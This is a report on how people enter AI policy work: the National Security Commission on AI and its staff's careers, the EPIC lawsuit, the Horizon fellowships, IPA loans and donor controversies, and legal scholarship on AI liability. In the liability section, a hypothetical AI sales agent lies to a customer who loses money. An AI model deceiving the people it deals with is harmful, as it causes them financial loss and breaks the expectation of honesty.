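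SCSP has also recruited experienced people who never worked for the commission. Chip Usher joined after 32 years at the CIA, and David Lin after 12 years at the CIA and the State Department. Paul Lyons came from the Pentagon after three decades in the Navy. The commission may therefore have affected recruitment most by leading to a permanent employer, although SCSP also hires many recent graduates.

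### Two careers

Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, joined the Defense Department in 2010. He was its country director for Afghanistan and later India, then an assistant to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He next served under Robert Work, who later became the commission's vice chairman, and as chief of staff to H. R. McMaster, the national security adviser. His SCSP biography lists no job in AI before the commission, but he knew from experience how the Pentagon and the White House make decisions.

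He has run SCSP since it opened, so the commission plausibly changed the direction of his career. He might have ended up working on AI anyway, because he was close to Work, who had helped to start the Pentagon's turn towards it. Still, a former country director for Afghanistan would probably not have spent the years since 2019 on AI without an offer of this kind.

Matheny's career looks quite different. He has a doctorate in applied economics and a master's degree in public health. *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) lists early jobs at places including Oxford University, the World Bank and the Center for Biosecurity. He then became director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops technology for American intelligence agencies.

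After leaving IARPA, he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. It opened in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. CSET also became a source of policy staff. Channing Lee studied China's technology sector there before joining SCSP, and Ben Buchanan went from CSET to the White House on an IPA loan. These loans let universities and other eligible bodies assign staff temporarily to federal agencies.

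Congress appointed Matheny to the commission in 2018, and he was running CSET while he served on it. In 2021, shortly after the commission's final report, he joined the White House, where CSET reports that he held three titles at once, all combining technology and national security. In July 2022 he became president of RAND, which has nearly 2,000 staff and annual revenue of over $350 million. About a year later, in ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, he said AI and other technologies could bring enormous benefits if people can "navigate these risks and put up guardrails". RAND has since published Mitre and Predd's paper on AGI and run crisis games about rogue AI.

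Matheny is the clearest case of a commission member who later worked on AI risk, but the commission had little to do with it. He had worked in biosecurity and led IARPA before Congress appointed him, and he probably would have qualified for his White House job without the appointment. Serving may have made him better known to lawmakers and to the officials who hired him.

### A gateway to what?

Elluru is better evidence than Matheny that the commission brought people into AI policy. She had practised intellectual property law for many years when the Patent Office lent her to the commission, where she directed research on responsible AI. She now leads SCSP's work on AI governance and intellectual property. Her computer science degree may have inclined her towards the subject, but the commission gave her a full-time job working on it.

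Entering AI policy through the commission didn't necessarily lead staff to work on catastrophic risk, and the commission gave them little reason to do so. Its interim report lists eight threats from AI. Most involve an adversary, such as China eroding America's military lead, terrorists using AI tools or hackers launching faster attacks. The last is accidents, and the report warns that interactions between AI systems could have "unpredictable and catastrophic outcomes".

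But the commission almost entirely set aside the risk of people losing control of a highly capable AI. It concentrated on "narrow" systems, which do particular tasks, because experts disagreed about when AGI might arrive. In the same passage, it cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of AI that surpasses humans, on the abilities that machines still lacked. The focus on narrow systems was defensible in 2019, when the best language models struggled to write a coherent page. It also means that a colonel could spend two years on the commission's staff without having to think hard about loss of control.

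The final report had much the same emphasis. Digital Watch's *US National Security Commission on AI releases final report* explains that half of it concerned defending the country and half concerned "winning the technology competition". In NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021), four of the eight chapters in the defence half had titles about dangers or safeguards, covering emerging threats, autonomous weapons, confidence in AI systems, and privacy and civil liberties. These made up a quarter of the report's 16 chapters, and none was specifically about catastrophe. Chapter titles are a crude measure, but FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast* similarly described the final report's main message as a call to put AI into use quickly.

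The commission also envisaged a modest role for experienced professionals. Its interim report divided the future government AI workforce into technical roles and "enablers", who included commanders, senior officials, lawyers and contracting officers. Enablers would learn the basics of AI and its ethics and apply them in their existing careers. This would spread knowledge of AI widely, but few enablers would make AI governance their main job.

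A researcher could test whether the commission changed careers by comparing its staff with officers and officials whom agencies considered lending it but kept. If both groups had moved into AI policy at the same rate by 2026, the commission would have made little difference. Interest in AI grew so much after 2021 that some of the staff would surely have entered the field anyway.

### Commercial interests

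Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which compete to sell cloud computing to the government, each had a senior executive on the commission. The commission recommended that the Pentagon build a platform for AI projects that would draw on "a pool of vetted cloud companies", and use commercial AI to automate administrative work. Schmidt had sat on the board of Google's parent company until 2019 and had since invested in a Pentagon contractor, Rebellion Defense. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, who had helped organise protests at Google against a military project, told WIRED that the commission was an "extraordinarily conflicted" body that could bring big technology companies hundreds of millions of dollars.

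Bajraktari replied that lawmakers and agencies had appointed the commissioners, that most of them didn't come from the technology industry, and that the commission had consulted hundreds of companies and academics. His numbers were right, but a minority can have a lot of influence over the subjects it knows best, and cloud computing was one of those subjects. Schmidt's spokesperson said that he had filed the required ethics forms and that Pentagon lawyers had reviewed them.

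Commissioners Moore and Horvitz abstained from voting on two chapters of the final report, including chapter 2, on the foundations of future defence, because of perceived conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report on how to maintain*. Abstaining didn't undo any influence they had on how the chapters were written, and outsiders couldn't easily judge that influence because the commission's early meetings were closed.

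### Closed meetings and the lawsuit

The full commission met five times between March 2019 and January 2020, and all five meetings were closed to the public. EPIC asked for records and access, and sued in September 2019 after receiving neither.

The government first argued that the Freedom of Information Act didn't apply because the commission wasn't an "agency". Judge McFadden (2019) rejected this in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. He held that, regardless of Trump's signing statement, the act creating the commission had made it an establishment in the executive branch, which the Freedom of Information Act covers. He compared the government's plea not to read the law literally to "a stranger offering candy to a child", a comparison that EPIC's *VICTORY* (2019) quoted.

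After this defeat, the government argued that an agency couldn't also be an advisory committee, which has to announce its meetings and open them to the public. In June 2020 the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the commission was both. The government also relied on an exemption for committees made up entirely of full-time or "permanent part-time" federal employees. The court found that the commissioners weren't permanent, because their jobs would end with the commission. It also considered their work "intermittent" and not part-time, because they all had day jobs and met irregularly. It ordered the commission to announce and open its meetings and to release its records, but dismissed some of EPIC's other claims.

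Recruiting busy executives for a few days a month was part of the commission's appeal, but it was also one reason the exemption failed. A body that copied this model would probably have to deliberate in public too, which might put off some candidates from companies and intelligence agencies.

In the preface to its final report, NSCAI says it is committed to transparency but does not mention that a court had ordered it to be open. By the time of the report, it had held five public sessions totalling about 15 hours, released more than 2,500 pages under freedom of information law and posted over 700 pages of drafts for comment. EPIC and the commission settled their lawsuit in July 2021, and EPIC (2021) credits the suit with forcing the commission to hold its public meetings. EPIC also obtained commissioners' ethics forms, including a 38-page one from Schmidt, with the details of the disclosures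 blacked out.

### Objections to the advice

The public meetings didn't change the report's direction enough to satisfy the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). The commission recommended risk assessments for government AI, an independent auditor and a task force to propose legal limits, but it proposed no binding limits for Congress to enact and didn't endorse a ban on autonomous weapons. Ben Winters, a lawyer at EPIC, thought the recommendations leaned heavily towards deploying AI out of fear of losing to China.

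In 2019, the commission argued that failing to develop military AI raised as many ethical problems as deploying it. It saw an "ethical imperative" to field reliable systems faster because they could make war more discriminating and save civilian lives. That argument depends on the systems being reliable, and the commission itself warned that countries in a hurry might lower their safety standards.

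Lucy Suchman went further in Tech Policy Press' *AI and National Security*, asking whether military dominance makes Americans safer at all or helps to create the hostility it is supposed to deter. Better safeguards would not resolve that question, and a commission led by a former deputy secretary of defense and a former chief executive of Google was unlikely to ask it.

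## Fellowships, loans and other placement programmes

The National Security Commission on AI gave officials temporary jobs in AI policy and then closed. Placement fellowships do something similar every year by selecting and training people and paying them to work for a fixed term in a government office or think tank. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs what is probably the best-known one in AI policy. According to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, Horizon has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, most of them working on AI or biotechnology, and its 2026 cohort had 35 people.

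### From application to permanent job

Applicants to the Horizon Fellowship answer written questions, have interviews and reference checks, and do a short paid work test. The application deadline for the 2027 cohort was 30 August 2026, and Horizon planned to make most of its offers by the end of November. The fellowship doesn't require policy experience, but it looks for knowledge of a technology from a job, a degree or serious private study. A diplomat who hasn't studied AI is therefore a weaker fit than an AI engineer with no policy experience.

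The new fellows train part time and online from January to March, so they can keep their jobs. They learn how the federal government works and how to write memos and analyse policy, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work on emerging technology. A former official would already know much of this and might get more out of a course on how developers test models.

In April and May, fellows decide which offices to approach. Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and prepares fellows for interviews, and most fellows get more than one offer. They usually start in the summer, after which the host directs their work and Horizon pays them. Binghamton University, which circulated Horizon's call for applicants, lists base salaries of $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. Fellows at all three levels also get $17,000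 towards benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington.

Horizon's senior level, new for 2027, is for people with roughly 12 or more years of full-time work, including a lot of leadership experience. Horizon expects to place them in jobs such as advising senior decision-makers. Until now, an applicant with 20 years' experience would have entered at the same level as someone with four.

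Fellows and senior fellows serve for 12 months and may get a second term. Horizon reports that over 90 percent of its alumni went on to full-time roles in policy and government, some at the State Department and the Department of War. A person who applied in August 2026 won't normally start a placement until about the following summer, which is the weakness of this design for anyone who thinks the next two years matter most.

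### A faster route for people with experience

The AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which Horizon announced in June 2026, cuts out most of that wait. Applications closed on 22 July, and Horizon planned to assess candidates over the next few weeks and place them in executive branch offices as soon as possible. Ogar (2026) writes in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* that Horizon wants people who can contribute "from day one" and encourages former government staff to apply. Intelligence analysts and US-China policy specialists qualify as well as engineers, provided they are US citizens.

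Fellows typically have two to six or more years of relevant experience and earn $170,000 to $200,000 or more. Senior fellows typically have 10 to 15 or more years and start at $250,000. Horizon expected to consider most applicants for the fellow track, so although the programme is for experienced staff, many participants may have less than the roughly eight years that would make them experienced hires.

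Ordinary federal salaries are capped at just under $200,000, so a senior fellow could easily earn more than the official supervising them. Fellowship pay makes it easier for someone to leave a company or law firm, but harder to stay in government afterwards, because taking a permanent job there could mean a pay cut of $50,000 or more.

How quickly the programme can place someone depends largely on security clearances. Horizon notes that the NSA and other intelligence agencies generally require full clearances, often with a polygraph test, and that the process can take a year or longer. An uncleared candidate going to the NSA might therefore start later than someone who applied for the ordinary fellowship that August and went to a think tank. Some work at the Energy Department, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and Treasury is unclassified, so an uncleared recruit could start there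 much sooner. Recent officials whose clearances are still active gain most from the programme's speed.

The government has a comparable programme, US Tech Force, which is recruiting about 1,000 technology specialists for limited terms. The Office of Personnel Management finds the recruits, but agencies have to hire, onboard and pay them. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* warns that this split could cause friction. It recommends that Congress give agencies money for the salaries and that agencies use interim clearances to avoid months of delay. An office with no money for a new post can take a Horizon fellow but not a Tech Force recruit. The drawback of the Horizon arrangement is that a private organisation pays someone who works inside the government.

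### A reserve of experts for emergencies

Even the Rapid Response Fellowship would be too slow if a crisis began tomorrow. To address this problem, the Institute for Law & AI's 2025 report on surge capacity proposed a National AI Reserve Corps. The report outlines seven crises that could plausibly happen within two to five years. In one, someone uses a model to design a biological agent. In another, an AI defence system fails and triggers an unintended military escalation.

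The report found that the government has some capable AI security teams, but they are often small and overstretched. Most of the relevant experts work in companies, universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres. The proposed reserve would draw its pre-cleared members from several of these sectors. Agencies would also sign "zero-hour" contracts that they could activate at once in an emergency. The report also recommends that agencies list the AI experts they already employ and train their hiring staff to recruit technical people, and that the government make clearance standards more consistent between agencies.

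According to the report, hiring procedures, clearances and conflict-of-interest restrictions slow down the existing routes for outside experts. A reserve could deal with hiring and clearances before a crisis, but conflicts of interest are harder to resolve in advance because nobody knows which company's model will be involved. The person who understands a malfunctioning model best probably works for its developer, which has a great deal to lose from an honest account of the malfunction. The developer would also want to keep its best engineers working in-house during the crisis.

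The reserve that NSPM-11 ordered is a vaguer version of this idea. The White House gave the Office of Personnel Management 120 days, until 3 October, to "initiate efforts to establish" it. An official could meet that deadline by setting up a working group. The memorandum doesn't guarantee that members will hold clearances before a crisis, which was the main attraction of the original proposal. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out that the memorandum also doesn't specify how the reserve will be created or on what terms the government could use private employees and their companies' proprietary knowledge.

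The 2025 proposal covered only technical experts. The memorandum's term "AI talent" is broad enough to include a lawyer or a diplomat, and responding to a crisis of accidental escalation would surely require someone who knows whom to call in the other country's foreign ministry.

### Programmes for senior people and programmes that admit them

Many fellowships accept experienced professionals but were designed mostly for other people. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, for example, is open to both early-career applicants and experienced professionals from neighbouring fields, and all fellows do a research project of their choice with an expert's guidance. This could be a pleasant way for a retired colonel to learn the subject, but it would use little of what the colonel already knows.

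TechCongress chooses people for their technical backgrounds and places them in Congress, so a software engineer with 20 years' experience would be a natural candidate but a former ambassador would not. In *Where They're Serving*, TechCongress announced 15 fellows for 2026, its sixteenth cohort, with specialities from defence technology to climate resilience.

According to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026), Horizon's Career Accelerator is also intended for a wide range of people, from final-year undergraduates to experienced policy professionals who have recently become interested in AI. Its grants suit mid-career people particularly well. Participants can apply for up to $100,000, which could support someone with a mortgage through the 3 to 12 months between leaving one career and finding a job in another. The programme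 is part time and remote, so participants can explore the field before resigning from their jobs. The second cohort had 45 participants, and Horizon had approved 15 grants by early 2026, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*.

The Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator is one of the few programmes designed from the start for mid-career security practitioners. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* reports more than 100 applicants and a first cohort from the US military, civilian agencies, national laboratories and elsewhere. Some members brief senior generals on nuclear weapons. Such people may do more good by staying in their current jobs with a better understanding of AI than by leaving for a think tank, so the number who change employers would be a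 poor measure of the programme's success.

The title "senior fellow" can also mislead, because a senior fellow may already work in AI governance. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists Ben Carroll, a senior fellow who has held posts in Britain's Ministry of Defence. Carroll has the background that recruiters want, but he had already led government work on AI regulation and was working at the UK AI Security Institute. A fellowship can help someone like him do better work, but it does not bring him into the field.

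Some think tanks appoint experts without training them first. The Frontier Security Institute's first 14 fellows include a former CIA analyst who followed China's semiconductor ambitions for a decade, and a war-game designer who has run crisis exercises for the White House. A donor can also pay for one person's work. In 2020, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made a grant to the Center for a New American Security specifically for Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who studies military AI. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico article (Bordelon, 2023), describes the grant. Posts like these suit well-known people best, since there is usually no open competition where lesser-known candidates could stand out.

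| Programme | Intended seniority | Host | Length and pay | Known outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon Fellowship, junior | Under 3 years, no PhD | Think tanks | 6 months; $78,000 base salary | Included in Horizon's alumni figure |
| Horizon Fellowship, fellow | 3+ years or a PhD | Executive branch, Congress or think tanks | 12 months, renewable; $130,000 | Over 90% of alumni took full-time policy or government roles |
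| Horizon Fellowship, senior | 12+ years | Executive branch, Congress or think tanks | 12 months, renewable; $190,000+ | None yet; starts in 2027 |
| AI Rapid Response, fellow | 2–6+ years | Executive branch | $170,000–$200,000+ | Too new to judge |
| AI Rapid Response, senior | 10–15+ years | Executive branch | $250,000+ | Too new to judge |
| Horizon Career Accelerator | Any | None; remote | September to May; grants up to $100,000 | 15 grants approved by early 2026 |
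| TechCongress | Technologists | House and Senate | Fixed term | 15 placed in 2026 |
| GovAI, Washington | Any | GovAI | One winter | – |
| AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator | Mid-career security practitioners | – | – | First cohort selected |

### What the placement figures leave out

Horizon matches nearly 100 percent of its fellows with a host, and a listing for an earlier cohort, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, gives the figure as 100 percent. This is a good record, but a high rate is unsurprising because Horizon selects and trains the fellows, and host offices don't have to pay their salaries.

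The alumni figure is more impressive but harder to interpret. Suppose 90 of every 100 alumni work in policy after their fellowships. The fellowship added ten people to the field if 80 of them would have found policy jobs anyway, and 60 if only 30 would have. Horizon chooses able people who want to work in policy, so the smaller effect can't be ruled out. The figure also comes entirely from cohorts without a senior level. A former deputy assistant secretary with an active clearance and many contacts might well have returned to government without help. The fellowship would then mainly have changed how soon they returned and how much they earned.

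Adding up the results of several programmes would count some people more than once, because the programmes share participants. Horizon and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, run a workshop on AI security policy for people considering a career change. According to Harvard University (2026), many past participants went on to the foundation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, the Horizon Fellowship or the Career Accelerator. A lawyer who attended the workshop, joined the accelerator and then won a fellowship could appear as a success in three sets of figures.

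Horizon could better estimate the fellowship's effect by following the finalists it narrowly rejected. They are probably similar to the people it narrowly accepted, so a large difference between the two groups' later careers would be fairly good evidence that the fellowship mattered. One cohort would be too small, but several together might be enough. With 35 people in each group, and about 80 percent of everyone ending up in policy, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 20 percentage points.

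A host's decision to hire a fellow with its own money is better evidence that the fellow is useful. An aide told Bordelon that the Senate Commerce Committee did this with its Horizon fellow. A committee with a limited budget has to forgo another employee to make such a hire, whereas a free fellow requires little more than a desk and some supervision.

### How an IPA loan works

Executive agencies can also borrow people on IPA loans, named after the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The person's home employer usually keeps paying their salary and benefits, and the agency may reimburse all, part or none of the cost.

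If a think tank lends an agency an analyst who earns $180,000, who pays for the analyst's government work depends on how much the agency reimburses. If it reimburses everything, taxpayers pay and the think tank mostly handles the payroll. If it reimburses half, the think tank's donors in effect contribute $90,000. If it reimburses nothing, the donors pay the full $180,000 for a person who may be drafting federal policy. The analyst has the same desk and boss in all three cases, so a colleague might never know who was paying.

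A loan appeals to experienced people, as the commission did to colonels, because they have a job to return to. It is less useful to people who have already retired or whose employer is ineligible. They would first need an eligible organisation to employ them, which a placement nonprofit can do.

Bordelon writes that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) also allows nonprofits to pay fellows on Capitol Hill. That may be wrong, since the act mainly covers federal agencies, and fellows in congressional offices generally come under House and Senate rules. Much of the later argument about "IPA fellows" conflates agency and congressional fellowships.

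### Politico's reporting on Horizon

Bordelon's October 2023 article started the public dispute over donor-funded staff. It reported that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license developers of advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

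Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a $30 million grant. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said that fellows shouldn't work on subjects their funders have an interest in. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who was backing the fellows. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy staff through a separate foundation.

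Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, objected more to the ideas. She feared that a focus on human extinction would draw attention away from the harms AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation, and that licences would entrench the few companies able to get them.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the fellowship didn't exist to pursue policy goals, didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and didn't steer fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said it had taken no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. He rejected the suggestion of a financial motive, arguing that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and help smaller ones. Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's current money came from Open Philanthropy.

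The evidence on screening is mixed. In August 2022, an Open Philanthropy document about the fellowship said it would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that the programme valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview. Even without screening, people worried about catastrophe would probably have been more common among applicants to a fellowship that began in that community than among technologists in general.

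Several hosts denied that fellows were steering them. Martin Heinrich's office said that its fellow always worked under senior aides, and Todd Young's said that its biosecurity fellow had little to do with AI policy. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan. The charge that fellows were serving the companies is hard to sustain on licensing, because the companies disagreed about it. OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked Congress for licensing, while Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed it. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that society "cannot rely exclusively on companies" to govern important technologies.

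Donors can influence an office's priorities without giving anyone instructions. A senator's office with few staff can follow only some subjects closely. If a donor offers it a free expert on AI and nobody offers one on nursing homes, the office will probably do more on AI, even if the expert has no agenda. Zwetsloot's answer to this problem was permanent in-house staff. He told Bordelon he hoped fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary.

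### Senator Cruz's letters

In July 2024, Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the Commerce and Transportation Departments and the National Science Foundation, asking how they had staffed the work required by President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported on the letters and noted that technology executives had earlier helped fund dozens of science jobs in the administration through IPA loans.

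In his letter to the Transportation Department, Cruz (2024) cited a White House announcement from April that agencies had completed every action due within 180 days but had hired only 150 people for AI roles. He suggested that borrowed staff might have done the rest of the work, but also mentioned other possible explanations, such as agencies pausing other projects or giving existing employees more to do. The low hiring figure therefore doesn't show that there were many loans.

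The letter cites Bordelon's article for its claim of improper influence, so that claim wasn't new evidence either. Cruz relied on a *New York Post* report for the statement that Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security Council and two departments. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, he concluded that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from the inside. His conclusion treats a charity as an AI company when the charity's main donor had only invested in one.

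Cruz had a stronger point about secrecy. Citing a 2022 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, he noted that agencies don't have to report their IPA loans to the Office of Personnel Management. He asked the Transportation Department for the name, office and duties of everyone on such a loan, and for the written agreements. People who think the influence claims are exaggerated should also want that information published.

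That September, Cruz widened the inquiry by asking Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, to explain RAND's part in drafting the executive order and to identify everyone at RAND who had worked with or for the government, including fellows, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). RAND had already told Bordelon that its rules stop funders from influencing its conclusions. Cruz then wrote to the Justice Department, urging it to investigate whether foreign organisations, including the British-based GovAI, should have registered as foreign agents, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*. The letter proves nothing about GovAI, but it might well make a retired American officer who wants to keep a security clearance hesitate to join its fellowship.

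### Export controls and the Buchanan documents

The dispute later moved from licensing to chips. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. One fellow had supported work on export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill giving American buyers priority for the most advanced chips. His office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

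Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that its fellows and donors span the political spectrum. The balance between parties supports part of this. An unnamed source close to Horizon also said that fellows disagree about export controls and that some are sceptical of effective altruism, the movement that much of the early funding came from. The claim about donors is harder to check. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles grants from tax filings, lists $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. It also lists about $17.4 million from three organisations that pass on other people's money, and the filings don't show who originally gave it.

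The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) describes how Matheny, then working in the White House, brought in Ben Buchanan on an IPA loan from CSET at Georgetown University. Buchanan helped design AI policy and became one of the main architects of the limits on selling advanced chips to China. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered government. In 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the export controls.

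The documents weaken the simplest version of the accusation. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits while he worked in the White House, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so the money came from taxpayers rather than Moskovitz. Anthropic's letter shows that the company liked the policy in 2025, which is poor evidence that anyone designed the policy for Anthropic several years earlier. The Examiner itself acknowledged that ties to CSET don't mean that donors dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

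Buchanan told the newspaper that he had taken leave from his professorship, had "scrupulously complied" with legal and ethics rules, and had answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He also said that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner asked RAND for comment from Matheny but didn't print any.

These replies leave a narrower criticism unanswered. Matheny chose a colleague from a think tank he had founded, and a loan let him do so without an open competition. This is an efficient way for a boss to get someone whose work he already trusts, but it limits the candidates mostly to people he already knows. A donor who funds a think tank's staff for years helps decide who those people are, even if the government later repays the full salary.

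Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He no longer gains personally when Anthropic does well, though his charity then has more to give away. Whether a loan like Buchanan's raises a legal conflict of interest depends on the rules for the person and the task, not on a donor's portfolio alone.

Agencies could settle many factual questions by publishing each loan, with the home employer and the share of salary the government repays. The terms of Buchanan's loan became public through a freedom of information request about four years after Matheny left the White House.

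## How lawyers and legal scholars enter AI risk work

Lawyers can often start useful work on AI risk sooner than other experienced professionals, because many of the open questions are mainly legal. Someone working out whether a fraud victim can sue an AI developer needs to know a lot about negligence but only a little about how the model works. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) recruits on this basis. According to its *Seasonal Fellowships*, applicants don't need to have worked on AI before, but the tracks on US and EU law generally require formal legal training.

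Gabriel Weil, a law professor with a background in environmental law, knew about AI risk for over a decade before working on it. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, he says he had thought of it as a technical problem and couldn't see what his role would be. In 2023 he joined a summer research fellowship, where he was the only lawyer among about 15 to 20 people and a mentor helped him with the technical side. He then used methods he already knew, since making an AI company pay for the risks it creates is a lot like taxing carbon emissions. Weil already had loose ties to communities that worried about AI, so his case doesn't show how to interest a lawyer who has never thought about AI risk.

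### Who pays when an AI system causes harm

Suppose an AI sales agent lies to a customer, who loses $5,000. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* discusses a case like this and finds that an ordinary negligence claim against the agent's developer would fail even if the developer had been careless, because negligence law protects people from purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. A human salesperson who told the same lie would have committed fraud, but an AI agent can't commit fraud because it isn't a legal person.

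Ramakrishnan wants courts to close this gap by giving developers a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. The customer would still have to show that the developer was careless, but a jury could infer this from a clear malfunction of the model alone.

Weil is more concerned with catastrophes and prefers strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if they were careful. If nobody knows how to build a safe system, a victim can hardly prove that a reasonable developer would have built one. Product liability law often raises the same difficulty, because the victim of a bad design has to point to a reasonable alternative. Courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Weil thinks they could extend it to training and deploying some AI systems, but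 doubts they will unless someone persuades them the danger is real.

The two scholars disagree partly about how to treat a model's benefits. A developer under strict liability pays for the harm that criminals do with its model but can't collect payment for all the good that others do with it. It might therefore withhold a tool that hospitals need to find flaws in their software. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law handles this better because a court can consider the benefits when it decides what care was reasonable.

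Ramakrishnan also warns that liability of any kind can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, because a company that finds a danger through testing creates evidence for a future plaintiff. Ramakrishnan therefore concludes that government bodies or independent experts need to check developers' work before harm occurs.

Others think it is too early for courts to take the lead. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, argued in 2025 that norms for AI were still too new for existing tort law to work well, and supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation. Weil replied in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that the moratorium could remove the accountability that states were starting to create and put nothing in its place.

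### Drafting bills and statutes

Anyone drafting a law to make AI developers pay for catastrophes has to choose a legal category for AI. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a model bill for each of two categories. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* treats frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity, and the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* treats frontier models as products.

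The choice would matter if, for example, a model shut down a city's hospitals although its developer had followed every known safety practice. Under the first bill, victims wouldn't have to show that the developer did anything wrong. Under the second, they would have to show that the model was defective but could also sue other companies in the supply chain. In a summary of the first bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) calls proof of negligence or defect "an impossible burden" when a few companies hold the evidence. The same objection applies to the institute's second bill, unless that bill's list of factors makes defects much easier to prove.

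Thresholds need the same care. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would limit developers' liability for "critical harms", which include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that developers would get this protection if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. On that description, a merely careless developer that had published its reports could be liable for an accident that killed 99 people but not for one that killed 100. A lawyer should notice this on a first reading, even without knowing anything about AI.

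Drafters have also avoided the question of whether a machine can intend anything. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) points out that recent California and New York statutes on frontier AI refer to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. Courts can then use established definitions of those crimes. Rhode Island's proposed S0358 takes the same approach to lawsuits. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, it would make developers liable for injuries to non-users if the AI's actions would have been negligent or intentional if a person had taken them, even when the developer had taken considerable care.

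LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes its attempts to influence official texts. In April 2025, LawAI sent comments to a California working group on frontier AI policy, recommending substantive changes on definitions, whistleblowers and liability. It was satisfied with the final report in June, but other people also commented, and the working group might have made the same changes without LawAI. LawAI also argued that the proposed federal moratorium raised problems under the Byrd Rule, which keeps provisions with no real budgetary purpose out of certain Senate budget bills. The Senate removed the moratorium, but the proposal had many other opponents.

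The best example is Christoph Winter, LawAI's director, who was a legal adviser to the European AI Office while it drafted the safety and security chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, which is voluntary. The annual report doesn't identify any wording that Winter changed.

### Powers that agencies already hold

New statutes take time, so part of LawAI's US team studies the powers regulators already have to gather information, monitor companies and enforce the law. One such question is whether an agency could insist on testing a model before release if the developer refuses.

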